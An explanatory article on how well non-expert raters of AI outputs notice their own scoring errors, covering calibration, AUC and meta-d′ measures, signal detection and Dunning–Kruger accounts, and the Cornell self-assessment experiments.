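# How reliably non-expert raters detect their own errors when scoring AI outputs

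## What it means for a rater to notice a scoring error

A rater judges answers, now often ones written by an AI system, by marking them correct or incorrect, scoring them on a scale, or choosing the better of two. Raters make more mistakes when the subject is partly beyond them. Their ability to tell which of their own verdicts are wrong is separate from how many they get wrong, and psychologists were studying this ability in other settings decades before people were paid to grade chatbots.

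Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's ratings, so that the models produce answers raters prefer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and an International Business Times article, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, reported that some projects had more than 10,000. Researchers also use human scores to measure how good a model is. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess legal work, 51 lawyers gave 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on AI-written answers. In many offices, a person reads an AI draft and decides whether to use it. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Human gold standards are built, not given* is somewhat skeptical of this practice.

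Many raters, unlike the lawyers, cannot skip tasks outside their field. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google reportedly had an outsourcing firm tell its raters to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. This is a fair point about format, since a rater can spot a broken table without medical training. But Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarising an investigation by the Guardian, describes raters with no special expertise checking the accuracy of answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. Cost explains much of this, since an oncologist's labels can cost up to $500 an hour, as *Metric Match* (2026) notes, and some tasks take several hours.

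Most raters in this position have partial mastery, meaning they know enough about the subject to form a verdict but not enough to be reliably right. Their self-descriptions are a poor guide to how much they know. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared themselves experts in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local student annotators were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform never made clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

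### What counts as an error

A scoring error is a rater's verdict that differs, for any reason, from the reference verdict, which is the one a study's researchers treat as correct. They take it from an answer key, a test or a panel of experts. According to International Business Times, one contractor admitted to sometimes choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. Those choices can also be scoring errors, but a rater who makes them can easily suspect that they are wrong.

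In arithmetic, the reference is indisputable. For much of what AI systems write, it is less certain because experts also disagree. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, addressed this by measuring how well experts agree with one another. Three professional translators annotated each segment, and the study used two of them as references and scored the third against each in turn. A non-expert's disagreement with the reference means little without such a measure for comparison.

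In the astronomy pilot of *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from abstracts alone. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models agreed with the professionals at 0.17 to 0.26 and with the non-expert at 0.10 at best. This may mean the non-expert was wrong, but even 0.26 is weak evidence that the professionals' labels were right. The researchers concluded that they had no real reference against which to validate any judge, human or model.

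Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. The Hindustan Times piece describes a hypothetical chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Until someone decides what the chatbot is for, it is hard to say that either reviewer has made an error. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with evaluative language, where several labels could be plausible for the same sentence and the labels were hard to assess without knowing what the annotators had focused on.

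Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and treat the majority's choice as correct, as The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Any rating that differs from the majority's then counts as an error. A rater who remains confident in such a rating may have missed a mistake or may be right that they didn't make one. The evidence on whether raters notice their errors is therefore strongest for questions with a settled answer.

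### Totals, single verdicts and corrections

"Knowing your limits" can refer to three abilities: estimating your overall score or rank ("I got about 80 of these right", "I'm better at this than most"), judging how confident to be in a single verdict, and finding and correcting a mistake. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call the overall estimate "global" and the judgment of a single decision "local", and expect local judgments to feed into global ones. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* notes that people can form confidence in a choice, and detect and correct their own errors, without immediate feedback, but that it remains unclear how they form the overall estimate.

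A rater who gets 75 of 100 verdicts right may correctly estimate that total and still have no idea which 25 are wrong. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* uses nearly the same case, a person who correctly believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right, to illustrate confidence that matches performance. The rater's estimate may even be a lucky guess, a possibility that McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise in *Skill and self-knowledge*.

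An inaccurate estimate of one's overall performance is also hard to interpret. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that someone who overrates their own memory may not notice its failings or may just dislike giving themselves a low mark, and that a single rating can't show which. The same caution applies to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with the lowest scores overestimate their scores the most, because it also concerns overall estimates.

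In real data, too, people's estimates of their overall performance can differ without a difference in how well they tell their right responses from their wrong ones. In *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, older adults gave lower estimates of their memory and perception than younger adults did, both before and after doing the tasks, although they performed no worse. Their metacognitive efficiency, meaning how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones given the person's skill, was also no worse.

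A rater can correctly doubt an answer without knowing the right one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which mostly non-expert participants saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct, then chose an answer themselves. In the subset of cases where the wording of the explanation ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but their own choices were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

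Conversely, a rater might feel equally sure of every score, yet catch several mistakes when rechecking all the items the next morning.

### Whether doubt falls on the right verdicts

A rater's confidence in individual verdicts can be judged on calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. If a rater is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they call 80% certain are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a rater's confidence separates their correct verdicts from their wrong ones.

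Fleming and Lau use a contrived example to show that being well calibrated is different from being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Someone answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her calibration is poor, because her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. But anyone who knew this pattern could use her confidence to pick out every error. A second person who also gets 60% right but reports 60% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, yet those reports wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

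The usual summary of sensitivity is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory.) One can grasp the number without drawing the curve. Pick one of the rater's correct verdicts at random, and one of their wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that the correct verdict got the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

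AUC = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(the two are equal)

It is 0.5 when confidence doesn't help tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, as with the person who always says "60%". It is 1 when every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, as with the woman with the 90s and 80s.

A rater's general level of confidence, called metacognitive bias, does not affect the AUC. Someone who lowers every confidence rating by ten points keeps the same AUC. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts this as the measure's main advantage over a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy. That seems right, because people can choose to use the low or high end of a scale, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* argues that this choice should not count as a difference in ability.

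Raters often give no percentages and may only mark some verdicts "unsure", but those marks are enough to assess whether they notice their errors. Suppose a rater scores 100 answers and gets 25 wrong. They mark 30 verdicts as unsure, including 15 of the 25 wrong ones.

| | Marked unsure | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Verdict wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

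The rater flagged 15 of their 25 errors (60%), along with 15 correct verdicts. Thirty flags placed at random would have caught seven or eight errors, so the rater did better than chance. Of the 70 unflagged verdicts, 10 (14%) are still wrong, which is below the overall error rate of 25% but too high to assume that an unflagged verdict is right. Pairing each of the 75 correct verdicts with each of the 25 wrong ones gives 1,875 pairs. The rater flagged only the wrong verdict in 900 pairs and only the correct one in 150, and the other 825 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.70.

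Measuring calibration requires numerical confidence levels, so suppose this rater means 90% by "sure" and 60% by "unsure." The rater is then slightly overconfident in both groups, because 86% of the "sure" scores and 50% of the "unsure" scores are correct.

The value of the flags depends on who acts on them. If an expert rechecked the 30 flagged verdicts and corrected every error, accuracy would rise from 75% to 90%. The other ten errors would remain because nobody would recheck them. If the rater instead reversed all 30 flagged verdicts, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the only options, they would fix 15 errors and create 15 new ones, leaving accuracy at 75%. The flags can therefore help a second person choose which verdicts to recheck, but the rater gains nothing by reversing those verdicts without further thought or knowledge.

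### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a verdict

Studies of AI answers often ask raters how likely an answer is to be correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did, which isn't quite the same as asking how confident raters are in their own judgment. A rater who says "I am 10% sure this answer is correct" doesn't lack confidence, since they think the answer is almost certainly wrong. Katyal and Fleming draw the same distinction more generally, between doubt about the world, such as whether Manchester United will win the league, and doubt about one's own judgment.

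Getting from the answer to the verdict takes a small conversion. Let p be the probability, in the rater's opinion, that the answer is correct. If p is above 50%, the implied verdict is "correct" and the rater's confidence in it is p. If p is below 50%, the implied verdict is "incorrect" and the confidence is 1 − p. In one line:

confidence in the verdict = the larger of p and 1 − p

Ratings of 10% and 90% express equal confidence in opposite verdicts, and 50% expresses no confidence in either. Some tasks build this into the scale. Fleming and Lau describe a scale from 1 (sure "A") to 6 (sure "B"), where the middle points, 3 and 4, express low confidence. In *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*, participants chose which of two boxes held more dots, then rated their confidence in that choice from 50%, labelled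 as chance level, to 100%.

Skipping the conversion can mislead badly. Suppose a rater sees 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. They give a 90% chance of being correct to 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and a 10% chance to the rest. This rater judges answers well, with an AUC of 0.80 for separating correct answers from wrong ones. But a 10% chance that an answer is correct converts to 90% confidence in the verdict that it is wrong, so all 100 verdicts carry the same confidence. The ratings therefore can't distinguish the 80 right verdicts from the 20 wrong ones, and the AUC for verdicts is 0.50. An AUC computed on answers mixes skill at scoring with the ability to notice one's own mistakes, and in this example it reflects only skill at scoring.

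The conversion suits verdicts with two options, including a choice between two answers, where 70% for one is 30% for the other. It also assumes that raters change their verdict at 50%. Someone reviewing medical advice might sensibly reject an answer they think is 60% likely to be correct, because accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) could do more harm than rejecting a correct one. They are then only 40% confident that "incorrect" is the true verdict, although rejecting the answer may be the right decision. There is no such formula for a mark of 4 on a seven-point scale. Researchers have to decide how far a mark may be from the reference before it counts as an error, and then ask raters directly how likely their mark is to fall within that distance.

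## Theories of why people miss their own errors

The best-known explanation for unnoticed errors is the dual-burden account. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that a lack of knowledge both causes unskilled people to make mistakes and stops them from noticing. In their main example, grammar, someone who doesn't know a rule will break it when writing and see nothing wrong when rereading the sentence.

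As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Judging whether an answer is right takes the same knowledge as producing a right answer.
2. People who score badly lack that knowledge.
3. So they can't see which of their answers are wrong.
4. So they think they did better than they really did.

### Where the dual-burden argument holds

Kruger and Dunning claimed that judging and producing draw on the same knowledge in some skills, but not in all. A basketball coach can spot a bad shot without being able to make a good one, and a poor golfer can see that the ball has landed in the wrong place. The claim suits grammar and logic, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. It also suits rating, because raters produce judgments, and deciding whether a proof is valid takes nearly the same knowledge as checking that decision.

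Kruger and Dunning tested the link between skill and judgment by having students act as raters. Several weeks after a grammar test, students from the bottom and top quarters graded five classmates' tests. The grades correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones, so the weak students were worse markers but still had some ability to tell better tests from worse ones.

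People also judge their answers by things other than knowledge of the subject. They cannot directly observe how good their knowledge is, so they must infer it from cues, as Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues explain in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023). People are usually right when an answer comes quickly or a topic feels familiar, and even someone who knows little can use these cues. But the cues can also mislead: according to Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, merely asking people questions about China makes them more confident that they can answer other questions about it.

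Low scorers on a good test mostly lack the relevant knowledge, but a low score can also come from haste or bad luck. A rater who clicks the wrong button, for instance, may realize it immediately.

Low scorers can see some of their own errors, at least when they have partly mastered the task. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound, then watched a video of it with an instructor. The students caught 92% of the glove mistakes that the instructors saw, but only 15% of the swab mistakes. They missed particular kinds of error, presumably the ones they hadn't learned about yet.

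People can also often tell which questions they are likely to get wrong. Fraundorf and colleagues review experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions, lost money for wrong answers and could skip questions at no cost. When the experimenters later made them answer every question, they did much worse on the ones they had skipped.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that raters who can't see which of their verdicts are wrong will overrate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues object that someone who can't tell their successes from their failures is no more blind to failure than to success. A rater who gets 60 of 100 verdicts right, with no idea which 60, might guess that they got 80 right, but might equally guess 40.

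Kruger and Dunning expect overestimation because people choose the option that seems best to them, so if they don't notice that it is wrong, they will assume that it is right. This has some force, but someone can pick the best of four options while believing it has only a 35% chance of being right. Kruger and Dunning also accept that people don't overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an engine. To overestimate, they write, a person needs a "minimal threshold of knowledge, theory, or experience" that makes their answers seem plausible. Ignorance therefore leads to overestimation only if something also makes the wrong answer look good or makes the person think their judgment is better than it is.

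### Confidence as distance from the decision point

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on unclear evidence, shows how much weak knowledge can contribute to people missing their own errors, even when their self-awareness is intact.

In a model of a rater marking answers "correct" or "incorrect", everything the rater notices about an answer adds up to one number, which is positive if it favours "correct" and negative if it favours "incorrect". Because the rater's knowledge is patchy, this number varies even between equally good answers. The numbers form a bell curve around a positive average for correct answers, and another of the same width around a negative average for wrong answers. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and describes how well the rater can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

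Researchers estimate d′ from the verdicts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct answers the rater accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept (the false-positive rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rater who accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of z(0.69) − z(0.31) = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

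An unbiased rater says "correct" whenever the evidence is above zero. In the simplest version of the model, confidence is the evidence's distance from zero. The rater says "correct" at both +0.1 and +2.5, but is much surer at +2.5.

This example compares two raters with perfect introspection, meaning each has full access to the evidence behind their verdicts. Correct and wrong answers are equally common, the standard deviation is 1, and both raters say "sure" when the evidence is more than 1 unit from zero.

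| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 69% | 84% |
| Verdicts called "sure" | 38% | 52% |
| "Sure" verdicts that are wrong | 18% | 4% |
| Wrong verdicts called "sure" | 22% | 14% |

The weaker rater rightly says "sure" less often than the stronger one, but is about four times as likely to be wrong when they do. This is because their evidence is poorer and sometimes points strongly the wrong way, not because their introspection is faulty. If they said "sure" only beyond 2 units, they would be sure of just 7% of their verdicts, and 8.5% of those would still be wrong.

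These raters needn't overrate themselves, either. In this set-up, the chance that a verdict is right, given evidence at a distance x from zero, is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′x))

At a distance of 1 unit, the chance that a verdict is correct is 73% for the weaker rater and 88% for the stronger one. If the weaker rater knows how unclear their evidence tends to be, they will say 73%, and their average confidence over many verdicts will be 69%, matching their accuracy. If they wrongly believe that their evidence is as clear as the stronger rater's, they will say 88% and be overconfident. In simulations by Fleming and Daw (2017, *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*), slightly wrong beliefs of this kind were enough to produce a range of over- and underconfidence. This explains overrating better than the dual-burden argument does, because the cause is a mistaken belief about how good one's evidence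 is, which a person with poor evidence may or may not hold.

### Separating poor evidence from poor introspection

Real people may not have full access to the evidence behind their verdicts. To measure how much they lose, researchers ask what d′ a rater with perfect introspection would need in order to separate right verdicts from wrong ones as well as this rater's confidence does. That figure is called meta-d′. Dividing it by the rater's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency:

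metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

Both raters in the table have an efficiency of 1, although the AUC of their sure/unsure reports is 0.61 for the weaker rater and 0.73 for the stronger one. A third rater might be right 84% of the time, so that d′ is 2, but say "sure" about 45% of their right verdicts and 22% of their wrong ones. Perfect introspection would produce those rates at a d′ of 1, so this rater's meta-d′ is 1 and their efficiency is 0.5. As Fleming and Lau interpret the ratio, half the evidence that went into the verdict was lost before the confidence rating.

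This makes it possible to split the dual-burden account into two claims, as McIntosh and colleagues do. The weaker claim, which is almost certainly true, is that people who know less have less evidence to use when judging their own answers, so their meta-d′ is lower. Fleming and Lau point out that when d′ is zero, every right answer is a lucky guess, and introspection can't identify lucky guesses. The stronger claim, and the only one that would add a second burden in any interesting sense, is that people who know less also make worse use of whatever evidence they have, which would make their efficiency lower too.

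The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small. If d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.1, an error of 0.1 in estimating meta-d′ moves the ratio from 1 to 2 or to 0. This matters for non-experts because the ratio is least reliable for raters who are barely better than chance.

### How someone can conclude that they have just erred

A rater in the simple model can never conclude that their own verdict was probably wrong. If the evidence is at −0.3, they say "incorrect". The same evidence can't also favor "correct", because if it did, they would have said "correct". Their confidence in a verdict can therefore fall to 50% but no further.

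In simple laboratory tasks, people often notice a mistake almost as soon as they have made it. To explain how, Fleming and Daw proposed a second-order model, in which the evidence behind a person's confidence is partly separate from the evidence behind their decision. The person assesses their own decision much as they would assess a colleague's. They know what the colleague decided, have their own impression of the answer, and have some idea of how reliable the colleague is and how much the two of them are relying on the same information. If their own impression strongly favors a different answer, they conclude that the colleague was probably wrong.

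The separate evidence need not come from a separate system in the brain, as long as confidence can draw on something the decision didn't use. It might be a second, noisy reading of the same information, or information that arrives later. In a simpler model, people can also detect errors because they keep collecting evidence after responding. Fleming and Daw treat that model as a special case of their own.

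How many errors this catches depends on how much the two sets of evidence overlap. Suppose a rater is right 84% of the time and their second impression is as clear as the first. If the random errors in the two impressions are independent, the model's equations imply that the rater will recognise about 57% of their wrong verdicts as probably wrong. The figure drops to about 34% if the errors correlate at 0.5, and to zero if the two impressions are identical, as in the simple model. A rater who misread "mg" as "g" may well notice on looking again, but one who has the wrong dose in mind will apply it to both readings.

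In Fleming and Daw's model, giving a verdict can itself make confidence ratings more accurate, because the verdict is a clue to what the person was thinking. They cite an anagram experiment in which confidence separated right from wrong responses better when people decided before rating their confidence than when they rated it first. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which metacognitive efficiency rose when people had information about their own response. The model also allows efficiency above 1, because the evidence behind confidence can be better than the evidence behind the verdict. Fleming and Daw say they routinely see such values in real data.

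The model can fit good, bad or no error detection because it has separate settings for the noise in the decision, the noise in the confidence and the correlation between them, and it allows people's beliefs about all three to be wrong. This makes it more useful for explaining why a rater missed an error than for predicting that they will miss one. Fleming and Daw don't claim that people always judge their confidence this way.

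### Feeling sure because of a wrong rule

In the models so far, ignorance is a kind of noise. A rater who knows less has vaguer evidence and, if they realise this, is less confident. But some errors come from consistently following a wrong rule. Dunning gives the example of schoolchildren who work out 33 − 17 as 24 because they always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The procedure gives them an answer every time, with no sign that anything is wrong.

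According to the misconception account, people who follow a rule consistently tend to feel that they are doing well. Dunning reports experiments in which this held whether the rule was right or wrong. Consistency is a sensible guide in many fields, such as arithmetic, which consists of applying the same procedures repeatedly. But a wrong rule can be just as easy to apply as a right one. McIntosh and colleagues reject the dual-burden account, but they accept that low skill and high confidence may go together in the special case where people consistently use a wrong rule.

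Suppose a rater scoring answers about statistics believes that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis (the assumption of no real effect) is true. This common belief is wrong because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. The rater will pass answers that make this mistake and fail answers that interpret the p-value correctly. In signal detection terms, the rater's evidence on these answers is strong but favors the wrong score.

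Someone who had never heard of a p-value couldn't make this error with any conviction, so misconceptions are a greater risk for people with partial knowledge than for people with none. Dunning argues that people need some familiarity with a subject before they will claim expertise they don't have. Hardly anyone would volunteer to perform a triple bypass, but many sports fans think they could manage their team better than its manager.

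People can mistake loosely related knowledge for knowledge of a subject. Dunning calls this "reach-around" knowledge and describes a study that asked people about products that didn't exist. They were more willing to claim knowledge of "Barjolet" cheeses and "Yamijitsu" stereos than of "Thompson" drill bits, apparently because they could draw on what they knew about French cheese and Japanese electronics. A rater with a general science background might make the same mistake when scoring an answer on astrophysics.

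*Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) examined how overconfidence develops over time. In four of its six studies, people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only probable signs of each disease. They didn't start out overconfident. After a few cases they formed theories about how to do the task, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose sharply in what the paper calls a "beginner's bubble". It levelled off for a while when later cases challenged those theories. A rater who never learns whether a score was right may keep a bad theory for much longer than these beginners, who saw cases that could prove them wrong.

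Dunning also describes errors that come from failing to think of something rather than from a false belief. In one experiment, people searched grids of letters for words and then estimated how many they had missed. They guessed 18 on average, but the real number was 154, and their guesses were unrelated to how many they had actually missed. They probably had no way to know, since they couldn't count words that had never come to mind. Raters face the same problem when they judge whether an answer is complete.

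### What the theories predict

The dual-burden account predicts that low scorers will overestimate their overall scores because they can't see their errors. Under the signal detection models, weak raters should overestimate only if they think their evidence is clearer than it is, and those who know how weak it is should get the total about right. If misconceptions cause people to miss errors, the largest overestimates should come from people who have learned a little and got it wrong, while complete novices should give fairly modest estimates. Overall estimates are poor evidence for choosing between these theories, because the noise-plus-bias account predicts much the same pattern even if strong and weak performers have equal insight into their own performance.

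The theories differ more clearly in what they predict about raters' confidence in single verdicts. If the only problem is poor evidence, weaker raters' confidence should separate their right and wrong verdicts less well, but their efficiency should be no lower than anyone else's, and they should be less confident on average if they know their limits. The stronger version of the dual-burden account requires their efficiency to be lower too. A misconception should produce high confidence in wrong verdicts on the questions it affects. If the rater is guessing on other questions, they could be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, which would put the AUC below 0.5.

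**Re-checking.** If the dual-burden account is right, looking again with the same knowledge should achieve little, but learning the subject should reveal old mistakes. To test the effect of teaching, Kruger and Dunning trained people in logic and then had them review a test they had already taken. In the second-order model, a second look can help even without teaching if it brings in something the first look missed. A rater who re-reads the answer from scratch should therefore catch more errors than one who re-reads only their own notes. Neither kind of re-reading should do much for a misconception, because the rater will apply the same rule, reach the same verdict and quite possibly become more confident in it. To catch that error, they need something from outside, such as a worked solution, a case where the rule visibly fails, or a person who doesn't share the belief.

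## Experiments that compare people's estimated scores with their real ones

The most direct way to check people's self-knowledge is to give them a test, ask how well they think they did, and compare their estimate with their real score. Kruger and Dunning did this in four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In each study, they sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's estimates with its real results.

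### Four tests at Cornell

The first study was itself a rating task. Sixty-five students scored 30 jokes from 1 (not at all funny) to 11 (very funny). Eight professional comedians scored the same jokes, but the researchers dropped one whose ratings didn't fit with the others'. Students whose ratings were closer to the comedians' were counted as better at recognising what is funny. The researchers accepted that humour is partly a matter of taste, and for the other studies they chose subjects with definite right answers. They gave 45 students 20 logic questions from a guide to the US law school entrance test, 84 students 20 questions on English grammar, and 140 students ten logic puzzles about cards.

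Students estimated their ability as a percentile, which is the share of the group they thought they would beat. In the last three studies, they also estimated how many questions they had got right. These are the results for the bottom quarter:

| Test | Students in bottom quarter | Real percentile | Percentile they gave their ability | Real score | Score they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
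| Jokes | 16 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic questions | 11 | 12th | 68th | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 17 | 10th | 67th | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 37 | 13th | 55th | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The top quarter of students underestimated their rank. On the grammar test, they were at the 89th percentile but put their ability at the 72nd. They were nearly right about their score, estimating 16.9 when it was 16.4. Kruger and Dunning concluded that strong students know how well they have done but think their classmates have done about as well.

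The gaps look smaller in scores than in ranks. According to an essay in Scientific American, the bottom quarter in the first logic study got about 10 of 20 right and the top quarter about 17, while both groups estimated about 14. The essay calls this "not terrible", which is fair, since the average estimate across all 45 students was 13.3 and the average score was 12.9. But the estimates were almost no guide to who had done well, as their correlations with real performance were only 0.05 to 0.19. If a company asked raters like these how accurate they were, the average answer would be about right, but the individual answers would be almost useless. The grammar students' estimates tracked their real scores better, with a correlation of 0.54.

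Except for the card puzzles, these are fair examples of partial mastery. Each grammar question had five options, so random guessing would have earned about 4 points out of 20, but the weakest students earned 9.

Students taking part for course credit had little reason to estimate carefully. But poor performers still overestimated themselves when Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, studied people in real-world settings and gave them incentives to be accurate. Alscher (2024), in *Civic Literacy im Jugendalter*, a German doctoral thesis, adds that neither money nor social incentives helped. Carelessness and boasting are therefore unlikely to be the main causes. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that regression to the mean must account for some of the gap between estimated and real scores, but thought it couldn't account for all of it.

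### Grading classmates' grammar tests

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back all 17 students from the bottom quarter and all 19 from the top. Each student received five tests that classmates had completed. The students knew that these five had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class. They estimated how many of the 20 questions each classmate had got right.

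The weak students ranked the tests less accurately than the strong students did (the correlations of 0.37 and 0.66 mentioned earlier), and they were also further off on the marks themselves. Their errors added up to 17.4 questions over the five tests, compared with 9.2 for the strong students. On average, the weak students misjudged each 20-question test by about 3.5 questions, and even the strong students were off by about 1.8. With so few graders, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

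Kruger and Dunning don't report how the graders worked, but the obvious method is to compare each answer with your own. Suppose a student who got 9 of 20 questions right grades a classmate who got 16 right this way. Their answers can match on at most 13 questions, so the grader will mark some correct answers wrong and give a score at least three points too low. The same grader would give 20 out of 20 to a classmate who had made exactly the same mistakes.

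After grading, the students looked at their own tests again and gave new estimates. Those in the bottom quarter raised their estimated percentile on the test from about the 61st to the 65th and their estimated score from 12.9 to 13.7, both further from the truth. Their estimate of their general grammar ability fell from the 67th percentile to the 63rd. All of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The top quarter raised their estimated percentile on the test from about the 70th to the 80th, much nearer their actual 89th, and left their estimated score almost unchanged.

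The strong students learned that their classmates were weaker than they had assumed, but the weak students learned nothing from seeing several tests better than their own. Each disagreement with a classmate showed that one of them might be wrong, but someone who trusts their own answer sees a better one as a mistake. Showing raters their colleagues' work may therefore do little unless they also learn whose work is right.

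Political scientist Ian Anson used a similar design in 2018. As PsyPost reported, he gave people a short quiz on politics, asked how well they thought they had done, and had them grade fictional peers on the same quiz. A peer's political party influenced low scorers' grading more than it influenced other participants' grading. When graders can't judge the answers well, they seem to rely more on what they know about the person who wrote them. Anson called the method a very artificial way to measure how knowledgeable people are.

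The Cornell grading study offers limited evidence about whether raters can detect their own scoring errors. Graders gave each test a total score without marking individual answers, and nobody asked how sure they were of their grades. The weak students clearly made more scoring errors, but they may still have had a good idea of which grades were likely to be wrong.

### Teaching people the rule they had broken

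Kruger and Dunning used the card puzzles to see what happens when people learn a subject after being tested on it. One puzzle showed four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and gave the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. They didn't need to turn over the 7, because the rule allows anything behind it.

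After the students had worked through ten of these and estimated their results, a random half spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules. The other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers, marked each one right or wrong, and estimated their total again.

In the bottom quarter, the 19 trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, close to their real score. They also lowered their estimated rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, which was still too high. The 18 untrained students, who went over their answers again without learning anything new, raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3, making it slightly less accurate.

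This is good evidence that ignorance kept these students' estimates high. The training came after the test and couldn't change anyone's score, so regression to the mean doesn't explain why only the trained students lowered their estimates. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can pick out individual errors, because the students' judgements of each answer add almost nothing to their overall estimates. In the bottom quarter, trained students correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. But students in this quarter had only 0.3 answers right on average, so anyone who marked all ten wrong would have scored about 9.7. Someone who thinks about six answers are right when almost none are will get three or four of the marks correct, whichever six they choose.

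These students' errors were also unusually easy to reveal through training. The students had probably applied one wrong method to every puzzle without doubting it, as the misconception account would predict, so learning the right method showed them at once that all their answers were wrong. A rater who has scored a hundred medical answers has no single rule to learn, and would have to work out which old scores each new piece of knowledge affects.

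### After a little learning

The Cornell studies compared people with different scores, so they don't show how confidence changes as one person learns. *Overconfidence among beginners* compared people's confidence in their diagnoses with how often they were right, from the first cases onwards. According to an essay extract on Hot Air (2022), the "beginner's bubble", a sharp rise in confidence after a cautious start, began after only a handful of correct diagnoses. A new rater who does well on a short qualifying test might react in the same way, though these experiments didn't examine that.

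*Overconfidence among beginners* also tested for this pattern in two studies of financial literacy. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood, while their real knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. This evidence is weaker than that from the diagnosis tasks because people of different ages differ in more than experience. Self-ratings and test scores are also in different units, so it is hard to say at what age the two match.

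Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, used four large surveys spanning 30 years. As the commentary *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024) explains, they measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know". They didn't ask people how confident they were. On this measure, someone who gets eight of 12 questions right and the other four wrong is overconfident, but someone who says "I don't know" to those four isn't. Overconfidence was highest among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the most negative attitudes towards scientists.

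The measure usefully records what people do on each question, but a wrong answer may be a guess the person has no confidence in. Guessing could produce part of the peak. Suppose two people each know the answers to two of ten true-or-false questions. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 2. The other guesses, gets about four more right and four wrong, and scores about 6. The guesser appears to have intermediate knowledge and to be overconfident, though the two know equally little. LIP (2023), the Portuguese physics laboratory behind the research, cautions that the measure may not work outside science or in surveys with heavy penalties for wrong answers, and that the results don't show what causes what.

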